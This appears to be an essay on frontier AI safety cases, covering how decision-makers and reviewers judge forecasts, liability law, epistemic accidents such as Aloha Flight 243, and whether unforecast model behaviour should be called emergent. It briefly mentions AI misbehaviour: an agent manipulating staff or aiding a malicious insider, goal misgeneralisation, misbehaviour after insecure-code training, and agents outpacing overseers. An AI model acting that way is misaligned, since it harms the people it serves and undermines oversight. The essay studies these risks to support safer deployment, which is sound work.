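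The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of another. For each of these, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five abilities:

- **Reason:** trace how the main claims follow from the evidence.
- **Explain:** describe the argument in their own words.
- **Predict:** say how the safety case would change if, for example, a piece of evidence became weaker or the company used the system for something else.
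- **Challenge:** come up with plausible defeaters.
- **Revise:** say what would have to change for the case to support the decision.

A decision-maker who relies on GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score on buffer overflows might have to say what would happen to the argument if better tools raised the score to 60%. This question is useful, but it tests their understanding of the argument rather than of the model. They could answer it perfectly without knowing that better tools would in fact raise the score. Testing whether they can foresee such changes would require comparing their forecasts with later results.

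No manager can personally reconstruct every part of a large safety case. Barrett and colleagues therefore allow decision-makers to rely on other people's understanding if they explain why their trust is justified. Decision-makers also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. A manager may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on something the manager doesn't understand, the manager has to learn it, justify relying on someone else, or treat the lack of understanding as a reason not to decide.

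Barrett and colleagues describe a long chain of trust, in which a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that this trust is justified. The engineers in such a chain make the actual predictions, so the safety case should name them and give their track record.

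Four people tried the method over 12 weeks on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The exercise changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Preparing the statements also made team members admit that they did not fully understand a safety case they had helped to write.

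The team devised tests for all five abilities, but nobody took them. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the tests are practical, that two examiners would agree on who had passed, or that people who pass make better forecasts. Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be particularly important to demonstrate.

### The best method available anywhere

European product liability law holds companies to a stricter standard than what a reasonable team would have known. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product, including software, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The new directive protects individuals against injury, damage to property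 and loss of private data, so much of the damage from a cyberattack on a business would fall outside it.

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An explanatory passage in the text issued by the Council of the European Union sets the standard at "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", not at what the manufacturer knew. A company therefore can't defend itself by showing that its own engineers were surprised. It also bears the burden of proof, as the developer does in a safety case.

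The relevant knowledge can grow after release. The defence refers to knowledge when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer controlled it, and a company that can supply updates still has control. Suppose a developer releases a model with a flaw that no existing test can detect, and six months later a university publishes a test that can detect it. If the developer is still updating the model, it may no longer be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw.

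Member states can also remove the defence, though new exceptions must be limited to particular kinds of product and serve a public interest. The manufacturer then has to pay even if nobody could have foreseen the defect. Liability law can require this because it also settles who bears a loss after it has happened. A safety case has to support a decision beforehand, so it can't rely on knowledge that nobody has yet.

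The corresponding idea in risk analysis is the black swan, a term Nassim Taleb popularized for rare events with extreme effects. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs, so the same event can be a black swan for one person but not for another. Offshore Norge's *Black swans* uses the term in much the same way for Norway's oil and gas industry.

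Aven distinguishes three types, and they call for different remedies.

| Type of black swan | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew that such an event was possible | Broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code, as far as anyone knew in 2024 | Research, and plans for reacting to the unknown |
| Others knew, but the analysts did not | A test score that another team already knows how to raise | Looking for better methods and asking outsiders |
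| The analysts knew of the event but thought it too unlikely to matter | The tsunami that struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 | Checking the assumptions behind the low probability |

A developer held to the best available prediction method has no excuse for failing to foresee what that method would have predicted. The main attraction of this standard is that developers no longer benefit from ignorance. It does not help with events that nobody knew were possible.

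The standard also has practical problems. A small developer may know about hinted scaling laws but be unable to afford the extra training runs they need. A method can appear too late for a decision, or a rival may keep it secret. People often learn which method was best only when the results arrive. A safety case could deal with these problems by naming the method used, any better ones the developer rejected, and the cost or delay that ruled them out. A reviewer could then judge whether rejecting them was reasonable.

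### When the best available knowledge is wrong

Even a developer who uses the best method can rely on a false assumption. The sociologist John Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls an accident "epistemic" if it results from a false technical assumption that people had good reason to believe at the time. Engineers can't test everything, so they have to decide which features of the real world matter. Some of those decisions will be wrong, and Downer argues that no amount of diligence can find all the mistakes in advance.

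Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its roof tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a tear in its skin. Strips of metal divided the skin into panels 10 inches square. A crack that reached a strip was supposed to turn, opening a flap that would let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed that smaller cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them long before they reached that length.

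Boeing had tested this by pressurising and depressurising half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as often as it expected in an aircraft's life, without producing any major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made only 89,680 flights. But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had flown in warm, salty air, and the glue between its overlapping metal sheets had partly failed. Salt water got in, corrosion put stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed beside many of them in a row. These suddenly joined into one crack that the strips could not stop.

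In Downer's account, the engineers used the best knowledge available, but it was wrong. The official investigators, however, named the airline's failure to detect the damage as the probable cause, according to *Boeing 737-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident. Several people had information that should have worried them.

| Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
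| Boeing | Cracks had appeared at several joints in other 737s, and Aloha's most heavily used aircraft were deteriorating | Recommended that airlines inspect all these joints, and discussed its findings on Aloha's maintenance only with the airline |
| The regulator | Boeing's recommendation | Required inspections only of the pair of joints that statistics suggested were likeliest to crack |
| The airline's staff | There were visible signs of corrosion across the fleet | Came to accept them as normal |
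| A passenger | There was a crack beside the door as she boarded | Did not tell the crew |

The joint that failed was not one of the two the regulator had chosen. Investigators also found cracks at those two joints that the required inspection should have revealed.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they concern different forecasts. Boeing and the regulator knew that these joints could crack. As far as the evidence shows, nobody knew that many small cracks could join up and make the strips ineffective. The loss of the roof was therefore an epistemic surprise, but better inspections based on existing knowledge might still have prevented it. Downer acknowledges that experts may dispute the example and says the argument doesn't depend on it. If even the best engineering knowledge contains uncertainties, some accidents will result from well-founded but false beliefs.

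Companies could abuse this idea to avoid blame, as Downer acknowledges, but it doesn't excuse every failure. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats the cause of the January 2024 panel blowout on a Boeing 737 MAX as a simple, preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance.

Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a normal accident, several minor faults combine by coincidence, as when a blocked filter, closed valves and a hidden warning light contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. The same combination is unlikely to occur again, and engineers learn little from it about the parts that failed. An epistemic accident is likely to happen again until somebody identifies the false assumption behind it, and engineers can then correct that assumption in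 every similar machine.

Epistemic accidents should also be more common in new technology. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium because they would have lost decades of experience with how it fails. AI developers replace their models far more often and have had only a few years to learn how such systems fail. Millions of users may depend on one model, so a false assumption about it can cause the same failure in many places at once. The best available forecast for an AI model therefore deserves less trust than an equally careful forecast for an aircraft. A safety case should state the assumptions behind its forecast so that people know what to watch after release.

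### An independent reviewer

A reviewer has less reason than the developer's staff to want the safety case to succeed, and may know about dangers that they have never studied. In the RobotCorp trial, comparing the safety case with guidance on disloyal employees revealed risks that its writers had missed, such as the agent influencing staff or helping a malicious employee gain access to systems. Outsiders had similarly found accidents that contradicted a premise of DeepMind's safety case.

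Reviewers can work only with the information they receive. For example, Boeing's findings on Aloha Airlines' maintenance never reached the regulator's inspector, who was independent but had less information than the airline.

Distance can also make people too confident. Downer notes that outsiders tend to doubt technical facts less than the engineers who produce them, because outsiders don't see the uncertain judgements behind a test. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case were more sceptical than its writers, but they had spent months looking for faults. A regulator who reads only a summary may be more confident than the people who ran the tests. Reviewers would predict better if they received the raw results and wrote down their own forecast before seeing the developer's. A large gap between the two forecasts would show where to look for a weak assumption.

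Reviewers need this access, but the public may not need it. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* that a model can be safer when attackers cannot predict how to break its safeguards.

### The operator or user who has to react

The best reason for a safety case to consider operators' predictions as well is that preventing harm can depend on the operator recognising a problem in time. If a robot fails in a way that its developer expected but the factory worker beside it did not, the developer's foresight is little help to the worker.

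A forecast that is adequate for a developer can be inadequate for a customer such as RobotCorp. DeepMind's safety case covered use inside Google, where the company could assume its own oversight. A customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight. The reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers tell customers under what conditions their safety claims hold and how the model is known to fail, as makers of safety-critical parts do in other industries.

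Operators predict poorly without this help. Aloha's passenger saw direct evidence of the danger but could not tell what it meant. People also tend to expect GPT-4o to make the choices they would make themselves. Experience may not help, since Aloha's staff saw corrosion so often that they stopped treating it as a warning. Even a well-informed operator may still be too slow. One unresolved defeater in the RobotCorp case is that the agent could act faster than its human overseers can respond.

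A developer therefore has to predict what its customers will do, including their mistakes, rather than leave the prediction to them. European law similarly requires courts judging whether a product is defective to consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which may differ from the use the manufacturer intended. If a safety case relies on an operator to stop the model, the developer should test whether real operators notice the problem and how long they take.

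### An ideal reasoner

An ideal reasoner's predictions wouldn't depend on a developer's budget or competence, so a developer couldn't gain from ignorance if its safety case were judged against them. But nobody can consult an ideal reasoner before a release, and knowing that one would have foreseen a failure doesn't tell the team what to test or the operator what to watch for.

Any general predictor also has limits. As the philosophers Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem in 2021 to show that no single program can decide for every AI system whether it is safe. They imagined a system that runs any program it receives and harms people if that program stops. A program that could always tell whether this system was safe would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning,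 no program can decide in every case whether another program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers still build reliable calculators.

They then argue that no useful safety predictor can exist for a single highly intelligent system. Such a system weighs reasons before it acts, and they assume that it can't know the result with certainty until it has done so. A useful predictor would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could run the predictor on itself. It would then know the result without weighing the reasons, which contradicts the assumption.

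Like Yampolskiy's proof, this argument does not rule out forecasts that are less than certain. It also applies only to predictors simpler than the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outsider who knew enough about a person's brain might predict what that person will choose for dinner, though the calculation would take far more work than making the choice.

### Predicting a more capable system

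A chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win, but not which moves the grandmaster will play. Similarly, people can predict that the next move of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, will help it win, even though they don't know what the move will be. If this worked for AI models in general, a team could predict that a model would do what its users wanted even if nobody on the team understood its methods.

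Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this forecast depends on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. The rules of Go define winning, and AlphaGo's past games show that it plays to win. People have to infer the goal of a system trained for general use, and they may infer the wrong one. Suppose a robot learns to find a red square in a maze. Its builders expect it to look for red squares elsewhere, but it may have learned to prefer a red floor, which would have led to the same behaviour in the maze. Outside the maze, with a supply of paint, it would then start painting the ground.

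Past behaviour can be good evidence of a system's goals, as AlphaGo's games are, if it comes from situations where different goals would lead to different actions. A hundred more runs in the same maze would not help the robot's builders identify its goal, but one run with a pot of red paint might. It therefore goes too far to conclude that predicting a system's behaviour from its goals is circular because people have to learn the goals from the behaviour.

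## Whether behaviour predictable only in principle should count as emergent

Any predictor that a safety case relies on may miss behaviour that a better-equipped one would have foreseen. Accounts of emergence disagree about whether to call such behaviour emergent. Broad would not, because more knowledge of the parts would have been enough to predict it. Bedau would call it emergent if it could be derived only by simulation, even if somebody had run the simulation in time. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère would if someone who knew the design still found the result hard to explain. For a safety case, the answer matters only if it changes what the developer has to do.

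### An invented safety claim

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores 12% on a suite of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a server. The developer has set a limit of 50%, above which a model would need much stronger safeguards. It plans to test a successor trained with ten times the computing power, and claims in its safety case that the successor will score below 50%. A standard scaling law forecasts 20%. A hinted law, which also uses scores from easier versions of the tasks, forecasts 35%.

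In the tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, the median error was 21 points for standard laws and 4.3 points for hinted ones. Adding these errors to the standard law's forecast of 20% and the hinted law's forecast of 35% gives 41% and 39.3%. Both are below the limit, so a hurried reviewer might accept the claim. If the two forecasts had been swapped, the sums would have been 56% and 24.3%, so the reviewer also needs to know which method produced which number.

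But a forecast can miss by more than the median error. Half of the past forecasts missed by at least that much, and the median doesn't show how large those misses were. Errors of 1, 3, 4.3, 12 and 40 points have a median of 4.3, and the median would stay the same if the last error were 88. An average can also hide large misses. The worst of the nine forecasts that van Adrichem and colleagues made with a teacher model missed by 6.6 points, twice the average error.

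To reach 50%, the successor would have to beat the standard forecast by 30 points or the hinted forecast by 15. The probability of that depends on how often very large errors occur. The table compares a bell curve with a Cauchy distribution, which can have the same median error but produces extreme errors far more often. Both calculations assume that forecasts are too low as often as they are too high.

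| Method | Forecast | Forecast plus median error | Error needed to reach 50% | Chance, bell curve | Chance, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law | 20% | 41% | 30 points | 17% | 19% |
| Hinted law | 35% | 39.3% | 15 points | 1% | 9% |

The standard law gives the lower forecast but less assurance, because its errors are much larger. The same median under the hinted law is compatible with either a 1% or a 9% chance of crossing the limit.

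The past forecasts are too few to show which is closer. Van Adrichem and colleagues made 19 comparisons, but these came from only five combinations of model family and test. If all 19 were independent and the new forecast were just like them, the chance that its error would be the largest so far would be 1 in 20. With five independent forecasts, the chance would be 1 in 6.

Those forecasts also concerned mathematics and academic questions, in cases where some models scored zero. The invented model already scores 12%, so a standard law has more of a trend to extend and might do better than its record suggests. But both methods might do worse on attacks that take many steps. A developer that trains fewer small models than van Adrichem and colleagues did can't assume its errors will be as small as theirs.

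### Yes: what nobody forecast in time counts as emergent

Some engineers already count behaviour predictable only in principle as emergent. *Understanding emergence in complex engineering systems*, a teaching resource from Britain's Engineering Professors' Council, applies the term "weak emergence" to behaviour, such as traffic flow, that people could predict in theory if they knew every interaction, but that is practically impossible to compute. *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a leaflet from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, says that nobody can claim confidence in a complex system's safety without understanding its emergent properties.

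Ronald and Sipper argue that the label "emergent" should lead to extra testing. People trust classical engineering because it rests on well-understood theories, and engineers know the range of conditions in which those theories hold. An engineer who trains a neural network has no such range, so confidence has to come from very rigorous tests. Ronald and Sipper therefore recommend a strict pre-launch review. They think it might at least have spared Apple some embarrassment over its Newton handheld computer, whose poor handwriting recognition became a joke in a national comic strip. They count neural networks as emergent even though anyone with the weights can calculate every output, so they don't reserve the word for what is unpredictable in principle.

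Reserving "emergent" for behaviour that is unpredictable even in principle could direct attention away from failures that people could have predicted. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), which examines the safety of systems made of several interacting agents, describes the simpler types of emergence as predictable in principle and concentrates on a type with multiple feedback loops that is not. That is a reasonable limit for a research paper, but in a safety case it could leave the simpler types without precautions. An unforeseen failure does as much harm whether or not someone could have predicted it.

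Probably the best argument for safety cases, which none of these sources makes, is that when a developer without a good forecast has to decide on precautions, it usually can't tell whether no method exists or it has overlooked one. If the precautions depended on the difference, the developer would have to know something that often becomes clear only in hindsight. It is safer to take the same precautions in both situations.

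Under this answer, a developer assessing the invented claim would first check whether anyone has adequately forecast the successor's score. A cautious developer would conclude that nobody has, because the two forecasts are 15 points apart and neither method has a track record on dangerous tasks. The developer would then treat the score as unknown, train the successor in isolation with the safeguards for a model above 50% already in place, and let nobody use it for real work until testers had run the suite.

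The developer would also test earlier, and could do so by training an intermediate model with √10, or about 3.2, times the computing power. Suppose scores *s* follow an S-shaped curve, so that ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power. This quantity is −1.99 at a score of 12% and 0 at 50%, so halfway between them it is about −1, which corresponds to a score of 27%. If the intermediate model scored 27% or more, the successor would be on course to reach the limit. The hinted forecast implies about 21% at that point and the standard forecast about 16%, so the test would also give some evidence about which law is right. It would not reveal a jump that came later.

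The word "emergent" doesn't determine how much precaution is enough. Two forecasts of 13% and 14% would also leave some doubt, but few people would want the same safeguards for them. Somebody has to decide when a forecast is good enough to avoid the label, and that decision depends on how large the margin and the likely error are.

### No: the label disguises ignorance

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, asks whether failures that nobody predicted from a system's parts, interactions or design are "emergent or just unexpected". Rushby thinks they are probably just unexpected, and that weak emergence reflects only the shortcomings of current theories. Traffic jams, for example, seem emergent until someone adds the rule that fast cars in heavy traffic can't overtake and have to brake. More sophisticated models even predict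 "phantom" jams, which form without any obstruction.

Rushby traces emergent misbehaviour to incomplete knowledge of three things: what people will require from the complete system, what each component can do, and how the components interact. This diagnosis is useful because engineers can investigate all three, but they may stop looking if they just call the misbehaviour "emergent".

The history of risk management gives some support to this worry. Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, complains that people in industry and government have used both images as excuses to wait for an accident before acting on the risk. Offshore Norge warns against treating risk as an inherent property of a system that people can't easily influence. A developer could make the same mistake by calling an unexpected ability an emergent property of the model when the real problem was too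 little testing.

The word would also clash with its use elsewhere in engineering. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues deliberately define emergence in a way that doesn't depend on what an observer knows. They call a phenomenon emergent if explaining it takes concepts that don't apply to the parts in isolation. Such a phenomenon is still emergent if it was predicted and surprised no one.

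Safety science treats safety itself as emergent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that this means safety has a short description at the level of the whole system but an unnecessarily complicated one at the level of its components. For instance, a car needs to avoid collisions, but a description of its brakes need not mention them. If "emergent" meant "not predicted in practice", the ordinary statement that a system's safety is emergent would mean that nobody had predicted whether the system was safe.

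Finally, the label "emergent" covers too much. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the usual definition, in which high-level behaviour arises from many low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether the meaning changes. In a safety case, a warning that the successor may gain "emergent hacking abilities" is no more informative than a warning that it may gain "hacking abilities". Ronald and Sipper's test is also too broad. They admit that any solution to a complex and vaguely specified task will be surprising and will therefore pass the test, and much of what people ask of language models is vaguely specified.

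On this view, the developer in the invented example should do more forecasting. A simple first step would be to hide the current model's 12% score, forecast it from smaller models with both laws, and compare the forecasts with the actual score. If the hinted law gave 13% and the standard law 2%, the developer would have reason to take the 35% forecast more seriously. It could also repeat the small training runs with different random seeds and ask outsiders to look for tools that would raise the current score. If the two laws' forecasts still differed widely after that work, the developer could postpone the larger run.

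This answer is less helpful when further work doesn't remove the doubt. Rushby accepts that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself, and thinks widespread emergent misbehaviour seems inevitable. He also allows that in complicated enough settings it may be useful to treat these failures as different in kind from ordinary ones. When doubt remains, the developer needs protection from what it still doesn't know, as well as better forecasts.

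### Drop the label and state the numbers

A third answer is to drop the word "emergent" and describe how good the forecast is. Tabatabaei Ghomi's point that predictions come in grades favours this approach, because no grade marks where emergence begins.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain what such a description should contain. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts sun all day, and past forecasts of this kind have been wrong one time in 20. If that record is a good guide to the future, the forecaster can claim 95% confidence. The 95% describes the forecasting process, whereas a 70% chance of rain would be part of the forecast itself. The same distinction applies to a safety case. A claim as strong as "The model poses no cyber risk" deserves little confidence, but a weaker claim, such as "The chance of losses above a stated amount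 is no more than 1%", may deserve more.

Paté-Cornell distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, and points out that Bayesian probability combines both in one number. A developer can therefore calculate the chance that the successor will reach 50% without deciding whether more knowledge could remove the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose the company in the invented example accepts a 5% chance of crossing the limit. With a bell curve, the hinted law needs a margin of about 10 points, which raises the forecast from 35% to about 45%, so the claim passes. With a Cauchy distribution, the margin is about 27 points, which raises the forecast to 62%, so the claim fails. For the claim to pass, the forecast could be no higher than about 23%. On the same S-shaped curve, that would limit the developer to about 3.7 times the current computing power before the next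 test, instead of ten times. To keep the tenfold increase, the developer would have to restrict the successor's use until the test was over.

The forecast is also only one step in the safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a small fragment of a case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needed 99.3% confidence, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the forecast warrants only 91% confidence, the conclusion cannot reach 95%, however strong the other six components are. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect that developers would find 99.3% very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and suggest that several independent arguments for the same claim might help.

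Offshore Norge offers the best objection to relying on numbers alone. Someone might assign a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to a terrorist attack, but the first figure rests on strong knowledge and the second may rest on almost none. Likewise, one developer could report a 9% risk based on 200 forecasts of similar tasks, while another could report the same figure based on five forecasts of mathematics scores. Paté-Cornell notes that a decision-maker may reasonably dislike this ambiguity as well as the risk itself. Developers should therefore report how many forecasts the figure rests on, how similar they were, and what assumptions it needs.

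It is much harder to give a probability for something that nobody has described, such as the effects of insecure-code training before their discovery.

### Four cases under one word

All three answers are easier to apply once the developer separates four situations that people call "emergent". These situations need different remedies, as Aven's types of black swan do.

When a suitable predictor has already forecast the behaviour, the developer should act on the forecast, record its expected range before the test, and monitor the assumptions behind it. The successor's score is such a case if the hinted law proves reliable on dangerous tasks. A forecast of 35% doesn't make the model safe, but the developer can use it to decide when to prepare.

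In other cases nobody has made the forecast, but somebody could have with a reasonable amount of work. The remedy is to do that work before deciding. Rushby describes a proposal by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini for tracking what remains unknown. Engineers rate their ignorance about each part of a system as low, medium or high and follow rules for combining the ratings. If the combined rating is too high, they consider replacing the least understood part with a simpler one. An AI developer could similarly use an older, weaker model for part of a job. How much work is reasonable must depend on the possible harm, since an extra month of testing may be too much for a spelling checker and very little for a model that might break into a power grid.

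Some behaviour can be discovered only by running the system, so the developer should run the complete system in isolation before anyone depends on it. In an abstract example from Rushby, engineers verify that components A and B together do one job correctly, and that A and C together do another. When all three run together, a failure in C disturbs the interaction between A and B, although A and B are working as designed. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines. For a language model, the complete system includes its tools, its instructions and any other models it works with.

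Even a complete run can miss a problem that depends on timing. Kopetz and colleagues give the example of deadlock in a seat reservation system. One kind of process reserves access to the payment records and then the seat records, while another kind reserves them in the opposite order. Either kind can run alone for ever without trouble. When both run together, each may hold the records the other needs, so that both wait for ever, and this can happen even after a thousand successful runs.

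Deadlock surprised the first engineers who saw it, and they could not explain it until about 1970. Kopetz and colleagues argue that in one respect it remains unpredictable even in theory, because nobody can say which of two exactly simultaneous requests will be granted first. Engineers can prevent this deadlock without predicting that, by making every process reserve the records in the same order. When a dangerous behaviour depends on unpredictable details, changing the design may therefore work better than forecasting or testing.

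Finally, some behaviours may be impossible to foresee with any available method, perhaps because nobody has thought of them or because the conditions that produce them don't occur in any test. Developers then need to limit the damage. Rushby recommends monitoring the assumptions behind a design and treating a component as failed as soon as it violates one. Paté-Cornell recommends watching for early signs and near misses, strengthening the system, and preparing a response. For the invented successor, this could mean limiting the number of users, blocking access to critical systems, and testing a way to shut it down. Rushby also suggests giving components more freedom to adapt, but warns that intelligent components can then work against the system's goals, as when the pilots of Air France Flight 447 responded wrongly to a fault and the airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

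All four situations can apply to a successor at once. Its score on the suite may be forecastable, more training runs may narrow the forecast, a full trial may be the only way to learn what it does with real tools, and it may have a dangerous ability that the suite doesn't cover. The situations also change over time, as they did for misbehaviour after training on insecure code. A dated record of the methods available would show such a change, which a permanent label would hide.

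A developer that can't tell which situation it is in should start with limits on damage, which help whatever the reason for its ignorance. It should relax them only as forecasts and trials show they are unnecessary.

### What a surprise should do to the safety case

Buhl and colleagues point out that developers in some industries start a safety case before they build the system and update it throughout the system's life. Feakins and colleagues want the same for AI, and warn that a case written only to approve a release can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A developer's response to an unexpected result is a good test of whether its safety case is more than paper safety.

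How much a surprise should count against the forecasting method depends on how large the surprise is. Suppose a reviewer starts out 80% confident that the hinted law's errors on the dangerous tasks follow a bell curve with the usual median of 4.3 points. The alternative is that the hinted law does no better on these tasks than a standard law, with a median error of 21 points. The table shows how three possible scores for the successor would change the reviewer's confidence under Bayes' rule.

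| Successor's score | Error in the 35% forecast | Confidence in the method afterwards | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 points too high | 86% | Check whether the testers missed some of the model's ability, then keep the claim |
| 47% | 12 points too low | 78% | Make a new forecast, and don't train further on the old margin |
| 55% | 20 points too low | 15% | Withdraw the claim, restrict the model and review every claim that used the method |

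A result of 47% does little to discredit the method, because an error of 12 points is about equally likely under both assumptions. The safety claim was also true. But only three points of the margin are left, so the old argument can't support any further increase in computing power. In Paté-Cornell's terms this is a near miss, and the developer should investigate it before there is a failure.

The 25% score is more reassuring than expected, and developers may be tempted to ignore that kind of surprise. Applying Bayes' rule raises the reviewer's confidence only because the calculation assumes the score is accurate, but weak testing could also have produced it.

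At 55%, the claim was false. Whatever the cause, the developer should first put the stronger safeguards in place or stop using the model. It should then find out whether a reasonable amount of testing would have revealed the problem, because the answer affects how people judge the developer and what it should repair. If it would have, the testing process was at fault, and other claims that relied on the same process are now in doubt. If no available method would have revealed the problem, the developer may have tested competently, but its models still need tighter limits until a better method exists.

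Feakins and colleagues also want the developer to review how it built the model. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash when tested. If a successor model unexpectedly learned to attack servers, the developer could examine which training data or methods contributed to that ability and change them for the next model. Only lowering the alert threshold would help the developer notice the danger but wouldn't reduce it.

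### Which objections survive

The objection that "emergent" excuses poor work is strongest where the label reduces what a developer has to do. Ronald and Sipper avoid this by making the label trigger a stricter review, but that gives developers an incentive to claim they forecast everything. Either way, a reviewer needs to see dated forecasts, and once those are available the label adds little.

The objection that "emergent" covers almost everything also still applies. Nearly all of a large model's exact output would count as emergent, so the label wouldn't help a reviewer decide where to look. A safety case can avoid both this problem and the clash with safety science by using plainer phrases, such as "our method did not forecast this" or "we know of no method that would have".

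The case for equal precautions also holds, whether or not the behaviour is called emergent. Until a developer has a forecast good enough for the decision, it should protect people as if no forecast were possible. This rule is burdensome if anyone can invoke it over any doubt, so the developer needs a way to show that it has done enough. For results that people have thought to measure, it can do this by stating error rates and margins. For dangers that nobody has described, it has no comparable figure, and the decision depends on how much damage the model could do before someone stopped it.
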